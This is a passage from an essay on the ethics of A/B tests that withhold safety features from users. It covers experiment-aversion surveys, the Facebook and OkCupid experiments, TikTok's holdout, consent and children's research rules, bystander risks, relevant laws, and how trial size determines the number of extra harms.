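The two groups then argued over statistics. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give the example of an experiment that serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't digest dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, then 30% will object to each dessert and 60% to the experiment, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. In the 2019 studies, each participant judged only one of the two policies or the experiment, so an experiment could score below both policies just because different people disliked different policies.

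The fair comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like less. The 2019 data didn't allow this comparison, so Dietvorst and colleagues collected new ratings to estimate it for seven of the nine domains. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to experiments. The original researchers didn't accept that this fixed a mistake and described it as an extra exercise that combined new data with some of theirs.

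In the other two domains, the hospital checklist and a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs, the critics objected to the stories themselves. The reader learns only in the experiment version that the director has thought of two ways to save lives and is giving each patient just one. A sensible reader might wonder why he doesn't use both the badge and the poster.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, partly settled the question by showing all three decisions to the same people. The study used five stories and had 1,955 participants.

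| Story | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Objected to the experiment but to neither policy | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked the experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% | 49% |
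| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% | 31% |

By the critics' own standard, people were averse to the experiment in four of the five stories. The story about cars supported the critics, and nobody seems to know why. Dietvorst and colleagues had said beforehand that a study like this would address the statistics but not the flaws in the stories. This objection is less convincing once participants see all the options side by side, because a director who chooses the badge for everyone is then just as obviously passing up the poster.

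So Simonsohn goes too far in calling experiment aversion a myth, but people in general don't hate experiments. About a quarter of participants objected to an experiment while accepting both policies in it, and more than a third ranked the experiment best of the three options. Most people preferred to test the blood pressure drugs, but the experiment still had the lowest average rating because those who disliked it disliked it strongly.

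### What later studies found

The original result is easy to reproduce with the original stories but harder with different ones. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports work by Mažar and two colleagues, who repeated one study exactly and then tried six variations. The exact repeat reproduced the result, as Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*. In the variations, people judged several hospitals on six scales each, and the aversion appeared on only some of the scales. Bas and colleagues object that the variations changed too many things at once to tell which of them mattered. That criticism is fair, but an effect that depends this much on the wording is an unreliable guide to how people will react to a real test.

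*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other Americans during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated an experiment comparing two options below the option they liked less, while 6% to 35% rated it above the one they liked more. But respondents showed no significant aversion to trials of new COVID drugs or vaccine protocols. The disease was new, and people could see that doctors didn't yet know what worked.

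The most useful recent study, *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), gave people a real decision about a German program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The program could send households a letter about what they would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or randomly assign households to one or the other. When the choice was hypothetical, 39% of people picked the experiment as the morally most appropriate option. The researchers then told 500 other people that one vote, drawn at random, would decide what happened to 200 actual households. Of the 500, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 officials and charity workers who deal with such programs.

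These figures slightly overstate the shift in opinion, because someone who thinks the letter is the most appropriate option may still find the experiment acceptable. Voters also had a chance to earn money later by predicting which method worked better, which gave them a personal reason to want the data, although making that chance much larger had no clear effect. And a reminder in a refrigerator is almost harmless. In the hypothetical part of the study, only 8% thought an experiment was the most appropriate option in the genetic testing story.

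Chlond and colleagues also found that people were less likely to support an experiment the more they thought was already known about the policies' effects. This and the COVID results suggest that many people apply a rough version of equipoise without having heard of it. If so, some of those who object to a test may have a sound view of experiments in general but overestimate how much anyone knows. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2026) describes a planned survey designed to distinguish a real dislike of evaluation from doubts about whether a study is reliable.

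### Facebook and OkCupid

Much of this argument began with an experiment on Facebook feeds. To test whether emotions spread online, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University altered the feeds of about 700,000 users for one week. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. In 2014 the researchers reported that emotions do spread slightly. Users' own posts became a little gloomier or more cheerful along with their feeds, and the largest effect was about one word in a thousand.

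The researchers hadn't asked users for consent to the study. In their paper, they treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. After the outcry, the journal's editor published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the usual principles on consent and letting people opt out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them. The journal didn't retract the paper. Facebook apologized and promised to change how it reviewed its research, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

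In that article, Meyer defends the study by arguing that the altered feeds hardly differed from what people might see in an ordinary week. Facebook's launch had also changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their well-being, and nobody had demanded an investigation. Simonsohn thinks people were angry about the sad posts and would have been angrier if Facebook had done the same thing to everyone.

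Both could be right, because they have different policies in mind. If the policy is hiding cheerful posts from people, imposing it on everyone would have been unacceptable, so the argument for the test fails at its second premise. But Facebook was already choosing everyone's posts by a formula whose effect on mood nobody had checked, and if that is the policy, the study was an attempt to check its effect.

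The tiny effect is only a partial defense. The researchers couldn't be sure of it in advance, and a tiny average across 700,000 people could hide a large effect on a few of them. They also counted words rather than measuring moods, and someone whose friends all seem happy may hold back complaints just because complaining would feel rude. Even Meyer thinks the researchers should have volunteered for an ethics review and told the users afterward.

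The dating site OkCupid admitted to a smaller experiment at about the same time. It told some pairs its algorithm rated as poor matches that they were well suited, to see whether the algorithm did any better than the power of suggestion. Meyer and Chabris note in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* that OkCupid had been sending people on dates from the start without knowing whether its algorithm worked. That is a good reason to test the algorithm, but not to lie about its results. OkCupid couldn't have told every bad match that it was a good one, so this test fails at the second premise too. It could have learned much the same thing by hiding the scores from some pairs and checking whether those with high scores still got along better.

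### What people object to

Meyer and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings. In the four experiments where they categorized the answers, 18% of the people who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint. Nobody in the policy stories had given consent either, and the researchers call the difference a puzzle.

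For an app, though, it is fairly easy to understand why people might object more to a test than to a change imposed on everyone. A company finds it hard to hide a change that everybody gets. Journalists, the company's own staff and their children all have it, and users can compare notes or leave together. Someone in a secret test group of 1% sees a feed that looks normal and has no reason to complain. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, makes a similar point about education technology, linking the public's objections to companies enrolling users unilaterally and not only to the research itself.

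But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Vogt and colleagues mention other work of theirs in which many people still objected when the story said researchers would get consent.

Unequal treatment seems to matter somewhat. In one version of the story about blood pressure drugs, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and each doctor always prescribes the same drug, so chance decides which drug a patient gets even without an experiment. The aversion was about 30% smaller in this version, and barely detectable with a different group of participants.

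About one participant in ten thought the experts in the stories already knew what worked, or should have known. That belief is mistaken about a hospital director choosing between two ways to display a checklist, but it might be true of a technology company with years of data on its users.

The studies provide the least evidence about motive. Adding the sentence about giving everyone the better method did not change ratings, but the people running the experiments in the scenarios all meant well anyway. No participant read about a director who was testing which checklist made more money. In a reply to Meyer and Chabris that Meyer quotes, the law professor Ryan Calo warned that "sometimes firms are experimenting to extract rent", which means getting more money out of customers without giving them anything for it. Someone who objects to that is not under an illusion, and Meyer's own conditions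 rule out such a test.

The research shows that some people make the mistake Meyer describes. It's hard to find a good reason to accept either of two letters about retirement savings but object to comparing them. But Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found about equally appropriate, and none of the scenarios involves a company withholding the version it believes is safer. So a company can't use these studies to dismiss people as confused when they object to its withholding that version.

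### A secret holdout and an announced lottery

Suppose two companies each withhold the same new filter from 1% of their users for two weeks. The first tells nobody. The second announces on launch day that 1% of users, chosen at random, will get the filter two weeks late. It explains why it isn't sure the filter helps and what it will measure, and it lets anyone who doesn't want to wait turn the filter on immediately.

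A user who ignores the announcement runs the same risk as a user in the secret holdout. But the company that made the announcement has given people a way out and made it harder to hide an unwelcome result. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists six ethical problems that Stéphane Baele identified in experiments on development aid. They include treating equal people unequally, failing to get consent, using people as mere means, and not answering to participants for damage done. An announcement helps with the last three of these four, but equal people are still treated unequally.

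Lotteries are usually a fair way to share something scarce, but a software filter isn't scarce, so the second company has to explain in public why anyone should wait for it. Its only good answer is that it doesn't know whether the filter works. If its managers would be embarrassed to say that, they should probably not run the test. Still, a test can be embarrassing to defend without being wrong, since the surveys suggest that a sizable minority may object even to a good one.

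Telling people about a trial can also distort its results. Meyer and Chabris point out that employees who knew about the two retirement letters might change how they saved. Users who know they don't have a filter may take more care, which would make the filter look less useful than it is. The most worried users would switch the filter on, leaving a control group of people who needed it less. A company could avoid both problems by telling people only afterward, but by then it would be too late to opt out.

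A company can also be open about its testing in general without saying who is in which group. Meyer praises Riot Games, which ran randomized trials of safety measures to reduce harassment in its online game League of Legends. Players didn't consent to each trial, but the company was unusually open about running them. She asks critics whether they would rather have game companies guess what works.

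Researchers on both sides of the dispute see problems with secrecy. Meyer and colleagues worry that managers who expect a backlash will give up on testing or do it in secret. Simonsohn tells companies not to be afraid to tell users about their tests, as long as they would be willing to give every version to everyone. A company that believes the old version is less safe will find that condition hard to meet.

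## Consent, children and people outside the experiment

When a company announces a lottery for a new filter, many users will never read the announcement, and those who do haven't been asked to agree. Informed consent requires that each person learn, before the study starts, what it involves and what could go wrong, and then agree to take part while free to refuse.

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a set of rules from the US Department of Health and Human Services, requires researchers to tell people the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternative that might suit them better. Researchers must also make clear that people can refuse or quit without losing anything they would otherwise have had. In a trial that withholds a filter, disclosing the alternative is awkward because the company has to tell people that they can have the filter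 by declining to take part.

### When researchers may skip consent

Under the same rules, a study needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people. The board may waive consent, or let researchers leave out something such as the study's exact purpose, if it finds that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk to the people in it;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
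- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do without it;
- the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare;
- where appropriate, researchers will tell people more afterward.

SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, complained in 2013 that boards struggled to interpret an earlier version of these criteria, and withholding a safety measure illustrates the difficulty.

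Risk is minimal if the expected harm is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine checkup. It makes more sense to compare the risk with those that people in general face each day than with those a company's users already face. Otherwise, a company could make any danger count as minimal by exposing its users to it for long enough. TikTok, for example, could argue that its holdout easily met the standard, since every user had lived with the old feed the month before. Under the general comparison, a company could probably get a waiver to withhold a warning about medicines that cause a day's nausea at worst, but not to withhold a filter that blocks suicide instructions.

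So waivers are easiest to get for the measures that matter least. Expert disagreement about whether a measure helps may not be enough to justify a waiver, though a company could argue that it means people who go without the measure face no extra risk on balance. In 2013 the HHS office that enforces the US rules took a stricter view of a medical trial that had randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within the range doctors normally used. It found that the consent forms had not properly warned parents that the oxygen level might affect whether their baby went blind or died. Many medical ethicists defended the trial, but the office had a point, because people can care which of two risks they run even when nobody knows which is worse.

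The definition of minimal risk also applies to each person separately. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that going without a measure gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm every month. That risk would count as minimal by almost any standard, yet in a holdout of 15 million people, about 180 would be seriously harmed each year.

The practicability condition is hard for an app company to meet, because it can ask every user with a single screen. When Foote and colleagues invited about 7,400 Reddit users to talk with a chatbot about their own toxic comments, 12% agreed. If 12% of TikTok's roughly 150 million US users had agreed to the holdout, the company would have had 18 million volunteers, more than the 15 million it enrolled without asking. Fewer people might agree to give up a protection, and many of TikTok's users were too young to consent, but even 1% would have been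 1.5 million volunteers.

A company has a better case for not asking for consent if asking would change the result, since people who know they lack a filter may take more care. But it can ask people to join the trial without telling them which group they are in, as drug researchers do. Both groups will then be equally on their guard, so any difference between them still comes from the filter, though it may be smaller than among unsuspecting users. This works for a change to a feed's ranking, which users can't see, but not for a crisis banner, because people notice whether they have one. For a banner trial, a board might let the company describe the study vaguely, as a test of different safety messages, and explain the rest later.

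Telling users afterward which group they were in, what the company found and how to turn the measure on is useful, even though it can't undo a harm or give anyone a chance to refuse. It probably also improves the test, because a manager who knows she will have to write to 15 million people has a reason to plan a test she can explain. The public learned about TikTok's holdout from a journalist, more than four years after it began.

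### Did users agree when they signed up?

Facebook's researchers counted acceptance of the site's data policy as consent to their experiment on emotions. Such agreement only covers what a person could reasonably expect from it. People know that apps change all the time and don't want a consent form for every minor design change, so accepting an app's terms may be enough consent for an unfamiliar layout. But someone who accepts those terms probably doesn't expect to lose a protection that most other users have.

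HHS's rules allow "broad consent", in which people agree to future studies without knowing the details, but only for storing and reusing their data or biological samples, not for changing what happens to them. Even then, researchers must describe the kinds of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. The rules also forbid any consent form that appears to release the researchers from liability for negligence, as many companies try to do in their terms.

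### Ways to ask without spoiling the test

A company that runs many tests could recruit a standing panel of adult volunteers. The volunteers would probably differ from other users, but the company can correct for differences it has recorded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safer feed cuts serious distress by 4 percentage points among people under 25 and by 1 point among everyone else. If 20% of the panel is under 25, the average benefit in the panel is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points. If 40% of all users are under 25, the company can reweight the result to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points for the whole app. It can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as loneliness, unless it asks both the panel and a sample of other users about them.

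The company could also ask people to agree in advance to tests it won't name. Users would accept that over the next six months the app may sometimes change or switch off certain features, including some safety measures, without telling them when. HHS's rules contain a precedent. They exempt some brief, harmless experiments on adults from most requirements, but if an experiment involves deception, the exemption applies only when participants agreed beforehand to be kept unaware of its purpose or misled about it.

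An agreement like this needs limits to mean more than a clause in the terms of service. The company should list the safety measures it will never switch off, cap the length of each test, and provide a button that restores everything at once. It should ask for consent again fairly often, because someone who agreed in January may be depressed by June. The default should be no, because some people will tap "agree" without reading.

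### A button that does nothing

Agreement in advance matters even more for a fake safety control like the one New York accuses TikTok of using. A company that uses one deliberately misleads the people who press it, which goes beyond withholding information. The product manager who objected to TikTok's test also warned that users might find it misleading, according to the complaint that Novak Jones describes.

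It is hard to see how a board could waive consent for giving people fake reset buttons. A waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and these people have already told the company what they want. The trial also harms users outside it, who have less reason to trust working reset buttons once they hear that some are fake.

The same test could be acceptable among adults who had agreed to it, as patients in placebo trials do. The company would tell them that some reset buttons would do nothing for two weeks, that it wouldn't reveal whose, and that they could leave the test at any time and get a working button.

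Withholding a safety measure can also deceive users, even without a fake button. If a company advertises a filter as protecting everyone but leaves it off for 1% of users without telling them, it has given those users a reason to rely on protection they don't have.

### Teenagers

Children can't give informed consent under HHS's rules. A parent or guardian must give permission, and a child who is old enough must "assent", which means agreeing, not just failing to object. Researchers therefore can't enroll children without asking unless a review board waives these requirements too. The exemption for brief, harmless experiments covers only adults.

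How much a board must establish depends on the risk. The table gives the four categories, each with an invented example of a test on teenage users that might fall into it. HHS's *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024) records an amendment in October 2024 to make the children's rules conform to the newer general ones.

| Risk to the child | What else the rules require | Parental permission | A test that might fit |
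|---|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | Nothing further about risk | One parent can be enough | Withhold a 60-minute reminder for two weeks |
| More than minimal, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent can be enough | Compare two responses to a crisis when experts are divided |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study involves experiences like those the child already has, and should yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Normally both parents | Ask teenagers with depression about videos that upset them |
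| Anything else | The study may help with a serious problem affecting children, and the HHS secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Normally both parents | Withhold a safer feed that experts favor |

A company can't justify the control group by the benefit to the teenagers who get the measure. A new filter may help the teenager who has it, but a teenager without it benefits only if the filter turns out to do harm. The second category therefore fits a trial when experts honestly disagree about whether the new version is better, not when the company is fairly sure that it is. Few experts would have recommended the old feed for the 16-year-old in TikTok's holdout, so if these rules had applied, TikTok would most likely have needed a public discussion and then the government's approval to include him.

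Asking for parental permission can also put a child at risk. A teenager may be talking to a chatbot about abuse at home, and the request could alert the abuser. The rules let a board waive permission when requiring it would not reasonably protect the children in a study, and they give neglected and abused children as an example. The board must then substitute another protection. In a chatbot trial, that might be a counselor who doesn't work for the company and can withdraw a participant.

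If companies leave teenagers out of trials altogether, which is the obvious solution, nobody will know whether safety measures work on the people whom parents and legislators worry about most. A company could test a measure on adults first and, if it works, give it to every teenager. If it still needs a trial with teenagers after that, it can compare two versions of the measure so that nobody goes without one. It also needs a fairly good idea of which of its users are teenagers, since some of them will have given a false age.

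### People who never joined

All of this protects the people in the trial, but bystanders outside it can also be harmed by what participants do or receive. If a company switches off an image generator's filter against fake nude pictures, the person in a picture may never have heard of the product, and can't consent to the trial or leave it.

Research rules give bystanders little protection. HHS's criteria for approving a study require a review board to weigh the risks to the study's subjects. A separate provision requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but it applies only after a problem has occurred.

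*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) gives two reasons why a company can't simply leave some Facebook comments unmoderated at random. The comments may harm other people, and malicious users could exploit the gaps. The study concerned Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, so the harm could reach someone who is threatened in a comment but isn't on Facebook. The researchers used a method that didn't require leaving any extra comments unmoderated, and found that in short threads, deleting a comment could also reduce later rule-breaking by others.

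People could exploit the gaps by making many attempts. Suppose a company leaves a random 1% of comments unmoderated. Someone who posts 100 versions of the same threat has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one gets through. Choosing accounts at random instead of comments may be worse, because a person who opens 100 accounts has the same 63% chance of getting at least one without moderation, and can then use that account for everything they post.

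Consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a volunteer can accept a risk only for himself. Relying on volunteers may even increase the risk to others, since the people keenest to join a trial of a chatbot with no harassment filter presumably include some who want to harass someone.

Not every risk to bystanders rules out a trial, though. Vaccine trials go ahead even though people in the control group may infect their families. In their Reddit trial, Foote and colleagues withheld a conversation with a chatbot, but the communities' moderators still removed toxic comments as usual, so bystanders kept the protection they already had. The moderators had also agreed to the study, so somebody other than the researchers had considered the readers' interests, even though not every reader had consented.

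One reasonable approach is to treat bystanders like participants whose consent a board has waived, and expose them to no more than minimal risk. This works well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withholding a filter against help with biological weapons creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills 8 million people. Spread over the world's 8 billion people, that is a 1 in 100 million chance of death for each person, which is far below the risks of daily life. The trial would therefore meet the minimal-risk standard, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 and the main concern is an attack that kills 8 million.

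A trial of a measure against dangerous misuse needs a limit on total harm as well as on each person's risk. Withholding a warning about nausea from 5,000 people can make at most 5,000 people sick, but withholding a filter on weapons advice from the same number could allow one of them to cause a disaster. Shrinking the trial doesn't limit the total harm, because it makes a disaster less likely but no less deadly. Determined attackers will also look for unfiltered access. A company should test such a filter by having people it trusts try to get past it, and leave it on for everyone else.

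### The gap in the Common Rule

The general part of HHS's rules is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share it. It covers research that federal agencies support, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A company that uses its own money can withhold a filter from 15 million people without anyone's approval, while a university team with a federal grant would need a board's approval to withhold the same filter from 200.

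A company's experiment may go without ethics review even when a university is involved. Cornell concluded that the Facebook study on emotions did not need review by its board, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher saw only the results. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the rule adequately protects people whose private data researchers reuse to develop AI, but that is a different problem from experimenting on them.

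Some consent rules apply even without federal funding. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, has its own consent rules for clinical trials, and these could cover a chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression. The FDA now lets boards waive consent for minimal-risk trials on criteria consistent with the Common Rule. A Maryland law also requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules. Two law professors argued in 2014 that this law covered Facebook's and OkCupid's experiments, but the state doesn't seem to have enforced it that way.

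Some companies have set up their own review, as Facebook did after the 2014 outcry, with trained managers who could refer sensitive studies to a larger group of employees. This is better than no review, but a review board under federal rules must have at least one member from outside the institution, and members can't help decide on studies in which they have a conflicting interest. Officials at the institution also can't approve a study that the board has rejected, and a company's board is much less useful if a vice president can overrule it.

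A U.S. Senate bill, the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, or DETOUR Act, would have required services with more than 100 million users a month to get each user's express consent to "covered research". Accepting the terms of service would not have counted. The services would also have had to disclose such research at least every 90 days and set up independent boards with the power to reject it. The boards would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission and report their members' pay and conflicts of interest. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced this version in July 2023, according to *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The AI policy database AGORA lists the bill as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act* (2023).

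The bill might not have stopped TikTok's holdout anyway. It covered only experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. That describes Facebook's study, but TikTok could have argued that it was measuring how much people used the app. The bill also did not count a child's or teenager's agreement as consent, but it defined teenagers as under 17, so a 17-year-old could have consented like an adult.

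### Laws that apply anyway

Consumer protection law applies to private companies whether or not they call their tests research. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and a fake safety button appears to be one. It can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A secret holdout fits part of this definition well, since people can't avoid a test they don't know about, but a regulator would still have to show the injury.

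States have similar laws. New York accuses TikTok of assuring users that safety was a top priority while knowingly keeping safety tools from some of them. Novak Jones reports that in September 2026 TikTok settled a broader case with Alabama for up to $300 million and agreed to change how the app works for teenagers there. A settlement doesn't decide whether a holdout is legal.

Under product liability law, people can sue over a badly designed product, often by showing that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design. A holdout may give them much of that proof, because the company has already built the safer version and runs it for everyone else. Companies can still argue that federal law shields them, as TikTok did in the case the boy's parents lost in 2025. Chatbot makers may find that argument harder to make. The same year, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit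 over another teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of Character.AI. The danger is that companies will respond to the risk of lawsuits by testing less or keeping fewer records, rather than by withholding safeguards less often.

Some states require particular safety measures for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, plus regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California passed a similar law in 2025, with reminders at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. A company that switches off a required measure for a control group would break the law, even if experts disagree about whether the measure helps. It can still compare two compliant versions, such as one that gives only a hotline number and one that gives the number and continues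 the conversation.

This makes sense for crisis referrals but less clearly for the reminders, which some researchers think could hurt isolated people. A company now can't test whether they do by leaving the reminders out for users in New York.

Congress may add more requirements. The House passed a bill on children's privacy and online safety in June 2026, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators thought it did too little to hold companies accountable. That August, the Senate committee that advanced the Kids Online Safety Act was also due to vote on two AI bills, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) criticized the package in *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote* as a threat to free speech and privacy.

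Legislators could avoid locking in an untested measure by exempting approved trials from the requirement to use it. Much would then depend on who approves the trials. A provision in the Clarity Act, a bill on cryptocurrency, would let companies seek waivers from financial regulators' rules for "AI test projects". ACLU (2026) objected in September that companies could use the waivers to experiment on people without oversight, treating Americans as "guinea pigs". An exemption for safety trials would be easier to defend if it required an independent board, consent from adult participants, and publication of the company's findings.

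## How many people must go without

A board that approves a trial of a safety measure also has to decide how large the trial should be. People in the control group go without the measure, so the group should be no larger than is needed to find out whether the measure works. But if the group is too small, they go without it and the trial still can't settle the question.

A trial can show a difference when the measure does nothing, or miss a real difference. When planning a trial, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of the first mistake, called the significance level. The chance of avoiding the second is the trial's power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, meaning that four out of five such trials would detect the effect if the measure works as well as they assumed.

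To compare two rates at these settings, the number of people needed is:

n per group = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the proportion of people harmed without the measure, and p2 is the proportion harmed with it. The term in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The 7.85 comes from the two settings. Researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is roughly the size of a typical chance difference. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.

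The table applies the formula to a measure that cuts a harm by 20%. (The figures are rounded.)

| Risk without the measure | People in each group | Harmed without it | Harmed with it | Extra harms in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35,000 | 350 | 280 | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 353 | 283 | 71 |
| 1 in a million | 353 million | 353 | 283 | 71 |

Only a handful of companies could enroll the 706 million people in the last row. But the last column hardly changes.

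### Seventy-one extra harms

Call the risk without the measure p, and the proportion by which the measure cuts it r. Then p1 is p and p2 is p(1 − r). For a rare harm, 1 − p1 and 1 − p2 are both very nearly 1, so the part in square brackets is about p(2 − r). The difference between the rates is pr, which gives:

n per group ≈ 7.85(2 − r) / (pr²)

Each person in the control group runs an extra risk of pr, so the expected number of extra harms is:

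n × pr ≈ 7.85(2 − r) / r

Because p cancels out, the number of extra harms doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. A trial of a measure that cuts harm by 20% results in about 71 extra harms, and a trial of one that cuts it by half results in about 24.

This happens because a trial gets its information from the people who are harmed. A count of harms varies by chance by roughly its square root. The two groups in the table have about 636 harms between them, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 25 between the groups. The gap of 71 is 2.8 times that. If the harm is rarer, the company needs more people to reach the same count.

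A board should therefore judge a trial by what the 71 extra harms are, not by how small each person's risk is. Seventy-one extra days of nausea may be acceptable in exchange for an answer, but 71 extra suicides almost certainly are not. Shortening the trial doesn't reduce the total if the harm happens at a steady rate, because halving the time halves each person's risk but doubles the number of people needed. To test a filter against weapons advice, the company would have to wait for about 350 attacks in one group and 280 in the other.

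The formula also implies that trials of modest measures result in the most extra harms. A trial would result in about 10 extra harms if the measure cut harm by 90%, and about 149 if it cut harm by 10%. Unfortunately, a trial is the only way to be sure that a modest measure works, while a dramatic effect may be obvious without one.

A company can reduce the number of people who go without by giving the measure to most people and withholding it from a few. The next table shows this uneven split for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, again with a measure that cuts the harm by 20%.

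| Share of people without the measure | People in the whole trial | People without it | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 million | 3.5 million | 71 |
| 10% | 21 million | 2.1 million | 43 |
| 1% | 198 million | 2 million | 40 |

A 10% holdout cuts the extra harms from 71 to 43, but the trial needs three times as many people in all. Going from 10% to 1% prevents only about three more. The company still has to estimate the rate of harm among people without the measure, and that alone results in 7.85/r extra harms, or about 39, however many people have the measure.

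These figures are for the smallest trial that can answer the question, and a company with many users can easily run a larger one. TikTok's holdout of 15 million people was large enough to detect a 20% cut in a harm that affected only 1 user in 70,000. To detect the same cut in a harm that affects 1 in 100, about 21,000 people without the measure would have been enough.

Often the best way to reduce the number of people seriously harmed during a trial is to count a milder outcome that comes before the serious one. If 1 in 1,000 people stuck in a filter bubble later comes to serious harm, then 71 extra people in bubbles means less than 0.1 cases of serious harm on average. But the trial shows only that the measure keeps people out of bubbles. Experts still need other evidence that bubbles cause the harm, and that the measure prevents the bubbles that lead to it.

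### What the answer is worth

The figure of seventy-one assumes that the measure works. If it does nothing, the control group loses nothing, and if it backfires, the control group is better off. A company has to weigh the expected loss across these cases against the value of the trial, which is the chance that the trial changes the company's decision multiplied by the gain if it does.

Take an app with 100 million users and a harm that befalls 1 in 10,000 of them a year, or 10,000 people. The company thinks a new measure has a 90% chance of cutting the harm by 20%, which would spare 2,000 people a year, and a 10% chance of raising it by 20%. It is considering a year-long trial with 3.5 million people in each group. (The app and its numbers are invented.)

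If the company would otherwise launch the measure to everyone, the trial withholds it from a control group that would have had it. The expected result is 0.9 × 71 − 0.1 × 71, or about 57 extra harms. The trial can improve the decision only if the measure backfires, and a trial of this size has about a 72% chance of detecting that. It therefore prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.72 × 2,000, or about 140 harms, for every year the company would have kept the measure running. At that rate, it makes up for the extra harms in about five months. If the chance of backfiring were 1%, the trial would add 69 harms and prevent only 14 a year. It would take almost five years to break even, and the product would probably have changed beyond recognition by then.

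Now suppose the company would not launch the measure without a trial, perhaps because it is expensive to run. Nobody in the control group loses anything, and the 3.5 million people who get the measure can expect 57 fewer harms in total. If the measure works, there is an 80% chance that the company will launch it after the trial. The expected reduction from a launch is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 2,000, or about 1,440 harms a year.

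The two trials are identical, including in the number of people who go without the measure. This gives a company an obvious reason to say that it would never have launched the measure without the trial, but that claim is hard to believe once 90% of its users have the measure.

A trial that can't change the decision has no value, so it can't justify even one extra harm. This happens when executives have already made up their minds. If they decide based on daily use, the trial can even do users more harm than good.

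### Counting the people who come afterward

For more than sixty years, statisticians have weighed the interests of people in a trial against those of people treated afterward. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton published models that start from the total number of people the decision will affect. Some of them enter the trial, and the rest get whichever treatment does better in it. A larger trial is more likely to show which treatment is better, but it gives more people the worse one and leaves fewer to benefit from the result.

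*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) showed that for large populations, the best trial size grows with the square root of the population size under a wide range of assumptions. If 100 times as many people stand to benefit, the trial should be only 10 times as large. In one of the paper's examples, 100 patients have a disease, the standard treatment is known to help half of them, and the best trial gives the new treatment to 9. In an example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, it is best not to run a trial for a population of fewer than about 3,000, and regulators should decide based on what they already believe.

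Researchers have very rarely used this approach, according to Stallard and colleagues. One difficulty is that nobody knows N, since a better treatment may arrive next year. A software company has a rough idea of how many users it has, though, and Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, worked out a version for companies. If there is no reason beforehand to favor either version, the best size for each group is:

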